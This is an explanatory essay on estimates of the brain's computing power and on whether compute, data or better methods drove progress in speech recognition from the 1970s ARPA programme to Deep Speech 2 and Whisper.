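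Moravec's figure for the retina is also open to doubt. Carlsmith notes that besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light, and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Scaled up to a whole retina, two neural networks that predict the output of real retinal cells would use about 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. If these networks are the right starting point, the brain's computing power is equivalent to 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

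Carlsmith rightly gives these higher figures little weight, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large, and scaling them from a few cells to a million involves a lot of guesswork. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories needs only about 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second to process ten images a second, although it takes in larger images and does much that the retina does not. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. Moravec's estimate for the retina is therefore probably too low, but perhaps not by a factor of 10,000.

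### Counting spikes

Sandberg also offered an estimate that avoids the retina. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. He took 30 billion neurons in the cortex and grouped them into columns of about 100, which makes roughly 10<sup>8</sup> columns. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10<sup>14</sup> links. At 100 spikes per second on each link and one instruction per spike, the cortex performs

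$$10^{14} \times 100 \times 1 = 10^{16} \text{ instructions per second}$$

or 10<sup>10</sup> MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's total. The spike rate matters a great deal here. If each link carried between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, the range that Carlsmith considers most plausible for single neurons, the same sum would give 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>, which is no higher than Moravec's total.

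Moravec objected to the whole approach, replying that what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it". Carlsmith later gave an example that supports this. Suppose someone who did not understand a modern graphics chip tried to estimate its computing power by counting how often its parts could switch. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second, so this method would give 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, 200,000 times the roughly 10<sup>14</sup> it actually performs. Counting spikes could overestimate a nervous system's computing power in the same way.

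### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does. He put most weight on a refined version of Sandberg's approach. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times per second, so there are 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> events per second. One operation per event would cover a simple model of how a spike affects the next neuron, and 100 would leave room for complications. That gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Working out when each of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 operations per neuron per second, which gives the same range. Carlsmith thought the computing needed for learning would probably fit within that range too.

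The second method scales up from a part of the brain whose job machines can already do. Carlsmith applied it to the visual cortex as well as the retina. For his middle estimate, he assumed that the image-sorting network would need 100 times as much arithmetic to sort images as well as a person, and that people use 1% of their visual cortex for the task. He called both assumptions "very made-up". The visual cortex holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would be worth 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second.

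The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. This limit applies to computing power only if each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, which is likely but unproven. The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. One rough version suggests that the brain is worth 10<sup>14</sup> or less, and another suggests up to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

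Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed at under 10%. The range is wide because neuroscientists do not know which details matter. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, the basic estimate would rise to between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>. One team needed a neural network using about 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second to reproduce a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. At that rate, the whole brain would need 10<sup>21</sup>. But many neurons seem to carry the same signal, so a model might safely treat them as a group. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

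Later work has not narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup>. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10<sup>16</sup> and cites a range in the literature of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, on the grounds that there is no canonical figure for how much computation a brain does.

Much larger figures are usually estimates for emulating a brain, which means reproducing its internal workings, whereas a speech recogniser only has to produce the right words. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports emulation estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second, depending on the level of detail.

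### The argument from sufficiency

These estimates allow an argument against run-time compute as the limit on speech recognition:

1. A person's brain recognises speech with the equivalent of at most *X* operations per second.
2. Computers reached *X* operations per second in year *Y*.
3. Machines matched human listeners only some years after *Y*.
4. So in the years between, something other than run-time compute held machines back.

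The argument needs only an upper bound. In a summary of his report, Carlsmith explains why with the example of someone who wants to build a brick bridge and studies an old one across the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, even though a better design might need half as many. *X* can likewise be far too high without weakening the argument, as long as computers reached it early.

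Using the whole brain for *X* would be very generous, since listeners also see, move and plan. Estimates for the auditory system alone are much rougher than those for the retina. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler judged that the areas of cortex relevant to recognising speech probably make up more than 1% of the brain. Hearing may be unusually demanding. Carlsmith mentions neurons in the owl's auditory system that respond to timing differences of less than ten millionths of a second, which owls use to locate sounds. A model that worked at that resolution throughout would need much more arithmetic, but transcribing speech does not require such precision.

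The table below takes 1% of several estimates of the brain's computing speed and gives the approximate year in which a fairly cheap machine reached that speed. It assumes that speed doubled steadily every 16 months between two points, Moravec's 500 MIPS for research machines in 1998 and Drexler's 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second for a high-end gaming graphics card in 2017. The last two dates extend this trend. The table treats one instruction as one FLOP.

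| Whole brain | Source | 1% of it | Cheap machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | Carlsmith, low end | 10<sup>11</sup> | 2008 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | Moravec | 10<sup>12</sup> | 2013 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | Carlsmith, best guess | 10<sup>13</sup> | 2017 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | Sandberg, from spikes | 10<sup>14</sup> | 2021 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | Carlsmith, high end | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2026 |

Drexler says that Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that the Chinese company Baidu described at the end of 2015, could approach or exceed human accuracy in English and Mandarin. If machines matched listeners at about that time, the argument holds for the first two rows, though the gap in the second is only two or three years. In the other three rows, machines matched listeners before cheap hardware reached *X*, so the third premise is false. If speech uses 10% of the brain instead of 1%, every date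 is more than four years later, and the argument also fails for Moravec's estimate.

The result also depends on whose computer we count, a question Hanson raised about the whole hardware argument. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, or a few times 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Very few speech researchers had access to one, but for someone who did, Moravec's estimate leaves a gap of about 17 years.

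Another difficulty with the second premise is that a computer as fast as the auditory cortex might still be unable to do the cortex's job, because the brain may use physical processes that are easy for living cells but take a lot of arithmetic to imitate. Carlsmith's estimates are meant to include this extra arithmetic, but nobody has tested them by building such a system. A machine also needs enough memory, and must move data in and out of it fast enough to keep its processors busy. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the speed of data movement, rather than raw processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

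### What a speech recogniser needs

For speech, we can find *X* better by counting the operations of recognisers that now perform about as well as people than by studying the brain. Drexler estimated that Deep Speech 2 needs about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per second to process live speech. That equals 1,000 MIPS, only about nine times the computing power of the hardware that Sphinx II used in 1992. Moravec wrote at the end of 2000 that 1,000 MIPS was just appearing in high-end personal computers. So a high-end home computer of that year was fast enough, in principle, to run a recogniser that nobody built for another 15 years.

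Drexler rounded his figures heavily, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact value. If the computing power needed was actually ten times higher, cheap machines reached it in about 2004 on the trend used above.

A more recent recogniser can be checked in the same way. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, has two parts. An encoder turns sound into an internal representation, and a decoder writes out the words. The encoder of the large version has about 0.63 billion parameters and divides each 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 frames. It uses nearly every parameter once per frame, for one multiplication and one addition, so it needs about

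$$\frac{2 \times 0.63 \times 10^{9} \times 1{,}500}{30} \approx 6 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP per second of speech}$$

This leaves out the decoder and attention, the step in which the model compares frames with one another. Adding both probably brings the total to around 10<sup>11</sup>. On the trend above, a cheap machine reached that speed in about 2008, and a 1998 supercomputer could have handled ten or more speakers at once. At two bytes each, the encoder's parameters take up about 1.3 gigabytes.

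Whisper's encoder needs about 60 times as much arithmetic as Deep Speech 2, so *X* depends on the system chosen. Drexler's estimate for the brain does too. He guessed that the task performed by Deep Speech 2 would occupy a tenth of the relevant cortex, or a thousandth of the brain. Deep Speech 2 needs 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per second, which gives 10<sup>12</sup> for the whole brain. With Whisper's encoder instead, the same guess gives 6 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Using such an estimate in the argument from sufficiency would be circular anyway, because the estimate already assumes that we know how much computing power the recogniser needs.

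A system also doesn't need to run in real time to be accurate, as McCarthy had argued about computer vision. At 1 MIPS, and with enough memory, Deep Speech 2 would take about 17 hours to transcribe one minute of speech. Whisper's encoder alone would take about 44 days. So even in the 1980s, a laboratory with the finished parameters of Deep Speech 2 could have shown near-human accuracy on a few sentences, but no laboratory had those parameters or a known way of finding them.

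### Running a recogniser and training one

Finding the parameters takes much more computing than running the program with them. In 1998, Moravec expected manufacturers to train programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's computer, and then copy the results into every machine they sold. The gap can be much larger. Carlsmith cites an image-sorting network that needed about 10<sup>19</sup> operations to train, a billion times the roughly 10<sup>10</sup> it needs to classify one picture.

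Drexler put the training of a recogniser like Deep Speech 2 at about 10<sup>19</sup> operations as well. The time this takes varies enormously with the machine:

| Machine | Speed (FLOP per second) | Time to train |
|---|---|---|
| High-end personal computer, 2000 | 10<sup>9</sup> | About 300 years |
| Supercomputer, 1998 | About 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | About 40 days |
| $150,000 machine for neural networks, 2017 | About 10<sup>15</sup> | About 3 hours |

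A home computer could have run Deep Speech 2 in 2000 but could not have trained it. A supercomputer could have trained it, but such machines were too expensive for AI research, and developers would have needed many training runs to find a good design. By about 2000, therefore, run-time compute no longer limited the accuracy of speech recognition, but training compute may have limited it in ordinary laboratories for another decade or more. Even with free use of a supercomputer, developers would have needed thousands of hours of transcribed speech to train the system.

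## Speech recognition from the 1970s to the 2010s and what ended each stall

Speech recognition had its first large test while AI researchers' computers were stuck near 1 million instructions per second (MIPS). In 1971 ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department (later renamed DARPA), began a five-year programme to build machines that could follow connected speech, which has no pauses between words. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists the goals. A system had to accept many speakers and a 1,000-word vocabulary, misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences, and use about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. A 1-MIPS computer would need five minutes to process one second of speech at that rate, so the goals allowed for slow hardware.

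### Hearsay, Dragon and Harpy

Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built a series of systems. Hearsay-I, from 1972, divided the work among separate programs for sounds, grammar and meaning. When the speaker was calling out chess moves, for example, the program for meaning used the position on the board to reject word sequences that made no sense. Hearsay-I got 45% of words wrong on average across a range of tasks, but only 7% in chess, for which the group had trained it carefully.

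James Baker's Dragon, from 1974, put all this knowledge into one hidden Markov model. Such a model treats speech as the output of an imaginary machine that moves from state to state. Each state stands for a short stretch of sound, such as the vowel in "no". At every time step the machine either stays where it is or moves on, and it gives off a sound. Fixed probabilities govern both the moves and the sounds. The recogniser hears the sounds but cannot see the states, which is why they are called hidden, and it looks for the most probable path through them. If *Q<sub>t</sub>*(*j*) is the probability of the best path that ends in state *j* after *t* steps, then

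$$Q_t(j) = b_j(o_t)\,\max_i\left[Q_{t-1}(i)\,a_{ij}\right]$$

where *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and *b<sub>j</sub>*(*o<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability that state *j* produces the sound heard at step *t*. The program keeps only the best path into each state, so the work grows with the number of states and not with the far larger number of possible sentences.

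Dragon still had to update every state at every step. It used 14 to 50 million instructions per second of speech and ran about 5 to 10 times slower than Hearsay-I, but it got fewer sentences wrong, 51% compared with 69%.

Bruce Lowerre then compared the two systems piece by piece and built a third, described in his thesis *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving between states. It also introduced beam search, which discards every path whose score falls too far behind the best one. Harpy's network for the 1,000-word task had 15,000 states, and the beam typically left about 3% of them to check. At 100 steps per second, that would cut the work from 1.5 million state updates per second of speech to 45,000. Beam search can discard the correct path if it scores poorly early on. A wider beam makes this less likely but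 requires more computation.

Four systems reached the final tests in 1976. The last column gives the average number of words the task's grammar allowed at each point in a sentence.

| System | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech | Words allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 9% | 85 | 33 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 76% | 92 | 105 |
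| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 56% | 500 | 196 |

Harpy, the most accurate system, used the least computation, though the last two systems had harder tasks. Harpy and Hearsay-II had the same task and test sentences, and Harpy was more accurate and faster. Hearsay-II's developers thought that Harpy's low computing needs had also helped its accuracy, because its builders could run more tests and tune it more. A better method therefore met the goals on hardware that had barely improved.

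The programme did little to test whether data limited speech recognition. Harpy adapted to each speaker using about 20 sentences. When Reddy's group tested it on spoken digits without this tuning, with 20 speakers, half of them new to the system, the word error rate rose from 2% to 7%. Over a telephone it reached 11%.

After 1976, a shortage of money limited speech recognition research in the United States. John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, had attacked speech recognition in a 1969 letter as the work of "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". According to *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), most American companies and universities responded by working on very limited problems or leaving the field. DARPA did not start another speech programme until 1986.

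### IBM runs out of text

IBM was the main exception. Its speech group began in 1972, and Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, soon took charge. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalled that IBM had worried customers might one day have all the computing power they needed, and that someone suggested speech recognition because it would use so much.

Jelinek's group treated recognition as a problem of decoding a message sent over a noisy line. Given a sound recording *A*, the recogniser chooses the word sequence *W* that maximises

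$$P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that someone saying *W* would produce that sound. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say *W*. "Wreck a nice beach" sounds much like "recognize speech". Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" twice as well, but people say "recognize speech" a thousand times as often. The recogniser then scores "recognize speech" 500 times higher.

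To estimate *P*(*W*), the group used trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it. The probabilities come from counting three-word sequences in a large body of text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion such sequences, and even 100 million words of text can contain fewer than 0.1% of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but some are things that people say. A model based only on counts gives those a probability of zero, so the recogniser is bound to get them wrong. Jelinek's group therefore mixed the trigram frequency with frequencies for shorter sequences, which are easier to estimate:

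$$\hat P(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) = \lambda_3 f(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) + \lambda_2 f(w_3 \mid w_2) + \lambda_1 f(w_3)$$

Here *f* is a frequency in the text, and the weights λ add up to 1. The same shortage affected the acoustic model. The sound of a phone (a basic speech sound) depends on its neighbours, and about 50 phones give 125,000 combinations of three. That was too many to estimate, so the group merged similar ones. In both cases a better method made up for some of the missing data.

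In *Twenty Years of Bitext* (Brown and Mercer, 2013), a talk with Peter Brown, Robert Mercer described how IBM's speech recognition group searched for text that a computer could read. The group first wanted everyday English with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. IBM's manuals and Voice of America broadcasts used too many different words. Typists then copied out about a million words of Nancy Drew, Lassie and other children's books, but these also used too many. The group finally found 1.5 million words of suitable sentences in laser patents. "There's no data like more data," Mercer said, and the collection grew with the group's ambitions. The group added 20 million words of Associated Press news, 60 million from a publisher of Braille books, and about 100 million from legal depositions, which IBM had paid hundreds of people to key in during an antitrust case.

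Computing power limited how naturally people could dictate. In about 1978 the group set out to transcribe office correspondence in real time with a 5,000-word vocabulary, and by 1984 it had done so using special processors. Speakers had to pause between words, and the system had to be trained separately for each speaker. *Speech recognition by statistical methods*, which describes a later version for the IBM PC, attributes the small vocabulary and the pauses to the need to run in real time. More text would have improved the system's guesses, but removing the pauses required faster hardware or more efficient programs.

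### Shared recordings and shared tests

When DARPA returned to speech research in 1986, its programme manager, Charles Wayne, made all the groups train their systems on the same recordings and take the same tests. Liberman writes that some researchers felt they were back in kindergarten. But the tests let funders see steady progress and gave newcomers a well-defined task and the materials for it. Meanwhile, Jelinek had been urging DARPA to assemble large collections of American text and speech, which led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania.

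Sphinx, which Carnegie Mellon built in 1987, solved Harpy's problem with new speakers. It could recognise continuous speech with a large vocabulary from people it had never heard. Huang, Baker and Reddy write in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that the key was to train a hidden Markov model on more speech from many more people. This gain came from data, while the improvements in its 1992 successor, Sphinx II, came mostly from better methods, although Moravec cited Sphinx II as evidence for the importance of computing power.

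The tests became harder as scores improved. According to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *The US ARPA Speech Recognition Evaluations*, the best systems of the early 1990s had error rates of about 15% on dictation with a 20,000-word vocabulary. In 1994 Cambridge's system had an error rate of 7% on a harder task with unlimited vocabulary. The organisers then switched the tests to radio and television news.

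The 1998 broadcast news tests give a rare measure of how much run-time computing power reduced speech recognition errors. In *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) report a lowest word error rate of 13.5%, down from 16.2% the year before. Among systems that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording, the lowest was 16.1%. The time limit therefore raised the lowest error rate by about as much as a year of progress had reduced it. This comparison is rough because different teams may have led the two contests.

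For products, the time limit was much stricter. Dragon Systems, which James Baker and his wife Janet founded in 1982, aimed from the start to sell the best recogniser that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. In 1997 it released Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which accepted normal continuous speech. Huang, Baker and Reddy say that the company stood out less for lower error rates than for simpler algorithms that gave more accuracy for the computation they required. Waiting for faster computers worked here because good dictation methods already existed.

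### Did accuracy stop improving in 2001?

Conversation is harder to recognize than dictation because people mumble, interrupt themselves and leave words out. The main test of conversational speech used Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers about an assigned topic. The first published error rate on it was about 78%, from a system trained on only a small part of the collection. By late 1997, the best system in the annual test had an error rate of 35%.

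Robert Fortner argued in *Rest in Peas* (2010) that progress had then stopped. He wrote that accuracy had levelled off at 80% in 2001, whereas people recognise up to 98% of words. He took the date from a chart from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran DARPA's tests. He wrote that adding data or computing power "made no difference", and that researchers who checked again in 2006 found nothing had changed. He thought the statistical approach had reached a dead end because the sound of speech does not carry enough information without an understanding of what it means.

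The chart does not support Fortner. Within days, a reader commenting on Econlib (2010) pointed out that he had picked the curve for Switchboard, which stopped in 2002 because the test ended that year. Another curve for conversational speech continued to 2004 and showed further improvement. NIST also kept measuring conversational speech after 2002, contrary to what Fortner thought. Its *Rich Transcription Evaluation* series began that year, and its tests of telephone conversations in 2003 and 2004 recorded some of the largest gains of the decade.

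Those gains came with much more data. Woodland (2004), in *STT Overview*, reported that DARPA's programme had collected 2,000 hours of telephone conversations, known as Fisher. This gave developers about ten times as much training speech as before, though with rougher transcripts. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* describes a system that used 2,100 hours of speech in every component. Its word error rate on the 2003 test was 16.1%, compared with 20.4% for the best system of 2003. IBM had also improved its training methods, so the added data does not explain the whole improvement.

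A second team, Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), did about as well, with an error rate of 13.5% on another set of conversations. That was 22.8% fewer errors than their system from the year before. The new system took about 18 seconds to process each second of speech, while the old one had no time limit, so the extra accuracy did not come from longer processing.

Fortner was more accurate about the years after 2004. DARPA's programme ended and NIST turned to recordings of meetings, so there are few official scores for telephone speech from then on. Moore shared his doubts about the methods, and had already concluded in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* in 2003 that more recordings would not be enough without better ways to learn from them. Liberman judged the same record very differently, writing in 2010 that many small improvements in algorithms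 had made speech recognition "quite workable in many applications" without any major breakthrough.

### Neural networks on the same recordings

Until about 2010, the best systems used a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves, to describe the sounds of each state in a hidden Markov model. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft made a breakthrough by replacing the mixtures with a deep neural network, one with many layers, while leaving the rest of the recogniser unchanged. The network takes in a short stretch of sound and estimates how probable each state is. It uses the same lower layers for all states, so every recording helps it learn every sound, whereas a Gaussian mixture learns mostly from examples of its own state.

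The first results came in 2009, when Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton tested the idea on TIMIT, a few hours of recorded sentences read aloud. Their network misidentified 23.0% of the phones, slightly fewer than the best earlier systems. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft achieved a large gain by applying a similar network to telephone conversations.

A 2012 review by Hinton, Li Deng and colleagues, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, presented these results alongside others from Google and IBM. All figures below are word error rates, except those for Bing voice search, which count sentences with any error.

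| Test | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures, same data | Neural network | Gaussian mixtures, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone speech, 2003 test | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
| Telephone speech, 2000 test | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | |
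| Google voice input | 5,870 | | 12.3% | 16.0% (far more) |

On telephone speech, the networks made about a third fewer errors than the old method when both were trained on the same 309 hours. A shortage of recordings can't explain why nobody had achieved this earlier, since the Switchboard calls dated from the early 1990s. The last column is also evidence against Fortner. With 2,000 hours, the old method did about as well as the new one did with 309, so more data certainly helped. Switching to the new method improved results about as much as training the old one on six times as much speech, although the systems differed in other ways and the factor is only approximate.

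But developers had already used those 2,000 hours by 2004. The old method's 18.6% on part of the 2003 test was no better than IBM's result on the whole test seven years earlier. Another gain of the same size from data alone would have required recording and transcribing perhaps 10,000 hours of conversation. The stall of the late 2000s seems to have come when more data still helped but had become too expensive to keep multiplying.

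The new method depended on computing power as well. Microsoft's network had about 45 million parameters. At 100 slices of sound per second, 309 hours make about 110 million slices. With the usual six operations per parameter for each slice, one pass through the recordings takes

$$6 \times 4.5 \times 10^{7} \times 1.1 \times 10^{8} \approx 3 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP}$$

and ten passes take ten times as much. A high-end personal computer of 2000, at 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per second, would have needed nearly ten years. A graphics processor of 2010 could reach about 10<sup>12</sup>. At a third of that speed, it would have finished in under two weeks.

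Graphics processors were built for video games, but they can do many multiplications at once, and training a network consists mostly of multiplications. Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported in 2009 that a graphics processor could train a deep network up to 70 times faster than an ordinary dual-core processor. Huang, Baker and Reddy credit these chips with making deep networks practical for speech. The speedup was small, however, when a network did not fit in the chip's memory, which was typically less than six gigabytes.

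The best description is that neural networks ended the stall once training compute became cheap enough to develop them. Speech researchers had tried neural networks since at least 1990, with smaller networks and smaller gains. A supercomputer of 1998 could in principle have trained Microsoft's network in about a day, but speech researchers did not have one. Cheap computing let them try the idea again at a useful size and repeat the experiment until it worked. Giving the same computing power to the old method would probably have achieved much less, because 309 hours of speech can support only a limited number of its bell curves.

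Later networks kept improving on the same recordings. A network with up to 14 layers, trained on 262 hours of Switchboard, had an error rate of 11.8% on the 2000 test, half that of the Gaussian mixtures, according to an abstract quoted in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition*. In October 2016, Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* reported an error rate of 5.8% on that test, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. On calls between friends and relatives, Microsoft's system had an error rate of 11.0% and the transcribers 11.3%. Microsoft had combined several large networks, but it still relied on the Switchboard and Fisher recordings, about 2,000 hours in all, most of which had been available since 2003.

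### What 12,000 hours added

Baidu instead collected more speech. Its Deep Speech 2, described by Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2015, used one large network to turn sound directly into letters, without a hidden Markov model or a pronunciation dictionary. It therefore had to learn from examples much of what engineers had built into earlier systems. The team trained it on different fractions of its English recordings and measured the word error rate on ordinary and noisy speech.

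| Hours of training speech | Ordinary speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Amodei and colleagues summarised this as about 40% fewer errors for every tenfold increase in data, which works out at 14% per doubling. The gains were uneven, however. Going from 120 to 1,200 hours removed more than half of the errors on ordinary speech, and the last doubling removed 11%. More data was still reducing errors at 12,000 hours, six times the size of the Fisher collection.

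These figures do not completely separate the effect of data from that of computing power, because training on more recordings also takes more computation. Training one model would have taken three to six weeks on a single graphics processor. The team cut this to days by spreading the work over up to 16 processors. Without the extra processors, Baidu could have had the recordings but been unable to try enough designs to make good use of them.

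### Sutton, Hinton and the case for shared data

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. One of his examples is the ARPA programme. By his account, statistical methods that did more computation beat methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

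Sutton's claim does not quite fit the 1970s. Harpy, which won, did less computation than its rivals. It used a hand-written grammar and hand-written rules for how words run together, and Lowerre had removed some of Dragon's probabilities. Jelinek called Dragon clearly the best recogniser of the programme, but the published error rates favour Harpy. Sutton's claim fits the following decades much better. IBM and Sphinx built on Dragon's kind of model, neural networks replaced the Gaussian mixtures, and Deep Speech 2 did away with the pronunciation dictionary. But his claim leaves out how much data each of these steps relied on. A general method with few built-in rules needs examples instead, and in the 1980s IBM had to search patents and court records to find enough.

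In talks, Hinton has given a more balanced list of reasons why neural networks disappointed in the 1980s: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose poor starting values for the parameters, and they used the wrong kind of unit. The last two concern method, but people usually quote the first two. For telephone speech, the shortage of data ended first. By the early 1990s researchers had the recordings later used to cut errors by a third, but they waited almost twenty years for affordable computers and a workable training procedure.

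Liberman puts more weight on the shared recordings and tests, which he thinks allowed many small improvements to add up. Other speech researchers partly agree. *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (2009) credits both faster computers and common collections of speech for the progress since 1975. It is hard to say how much the tests contributed, since no comparable field went without them. But they clearly helped in 2011. Microsoft's result persuaded other laboratories because it used familiar recordings and a familiar test, so rivals could not attribute it to better data.

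Huang, Baker and Reddy come closest to saying that data mattered most. They write that the basic algorithms had not changed substantially in 40 years, and that the power of modern systems comes mainly from collecting and learning from very large datasets. That is a fair account of commercial voice search, which could draw on millions of hours of users' speech, but it does not explain the telephone results, where error rates fell from 23.6% to 11.8% without additional recordings.

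| Date | Turning point | What changed | What changed little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Harpy meets ARPA's goals | Method: a single network and beam search | Computer speed, data |
| 1984 | IBM transcribes 5,000 words in real time, with pauses | Statistical method, more text, special processors | |
| 1987 | Sphinx recognises new speakers | Data: recordings of many more people | Basic type of model |
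| 1992 | Sphinx II cuts errors from about 20% to 5% | Method: finer models of sounds | Training recordings |
| 1997 | Continuous dictation on home computers | Run-time compute, simpler algorithms | Basic type of model |
| 2004 | Telephone errors fall by about a fifth in a year | Data: ten times as much speech; also training methods | Basic type of model |
| 2011 | Neural networks cut telephone errors by a third | Method, made practical by graphics processors | Training recordings |
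| 2015 | Deep Speech 2 learns from 12,000 hours | Data, training compute and method | |
| 2016 | Microsoft matches professional transcribers | Method and training compute | Public telephone recordings |

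## How much speech a listener hears and how much a machine needs

Twenty years before Microsoft's system matched professional transcribers on telephone calls, machines were well behind people on every kind of speech. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared the lowest published error rates for listeners and machines on six collections of recordings. The machines typically made about ten times as many errors as the listeners.

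| Material | People | Best machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 0.009% | 0.72% | 80 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% | 3 |
| Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, no help from grammar | 2% | 17% | 9 |
| Newspaper sentences with car noise | 1% | 12.8% | 13 |
| Business news, good microphone | 0.4% | 6.6% | 17 |
| Business news, cheap microphone | 0.8% | 24% | 30 |
| Telephone conversations | 4% | 43% | 11 |

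The figures for digits count every string that contains a mistake. The others count single letters or words.

Lippmann's method made both machines and listeners look better than they were. Developers tuned each recogniser to a particular collection, so no single one did this well on all of them. The human figures for business news come from committees of three listeners, whose majority vote removed careless slips. Over all microphones, the committees got 0.5% of words wrong and individual listeners 1.9%, so the gap on business news would be about a quarter as large if machines were compared with individuals.

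People recognised words well even when the sentences made no sense. Three listeners heard random words in a fixed sentence frame, as in "The cuff golf told the hold dive", and missed 2% of them. In the closest machine test, a recogniser that had to treat 1,000 words as equally likely at every point got 17% wrong. Lippmann inferred that people were better than machines at hearing the sounds themselves, not only at guessing from context.

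### A lifetime of speech

Roger Moore of 20/20 Speech, a British company, started his 2003 study from the gap Lippmann had found between human listeners and machines. Speech researchers were asking for ever larger collections of recordings, from 50 hours to 500 and then 5,000. Moore wanted to know how many hours of speech a recogniser would need to match a human listener, and how many hours the listener had needed.

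Little had been published on how much speech people hear, so Moore pieced together an estimate from different ages.

| Age | Basis | Speech heard per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | A study by van de Weijer: 20 minutes a day of speech directed at a baby | 120 hours |
| Two to three | Hart and Risley's study of 42 American families: about 6 million words a year, at 120 words a minute | 800 hours |
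| Adult | An assumed two hours a day of listening in conversation, plus 3.7 hours of radio or television | 2,000 hours |

Moore added these up and rounded the totals to about 1,000 hours of speech by age two, 10,000 by ten, 100,000 by fifty and 150,000 by eighty. The figure for age ten matters most because he thought children can recognise speech well by then.

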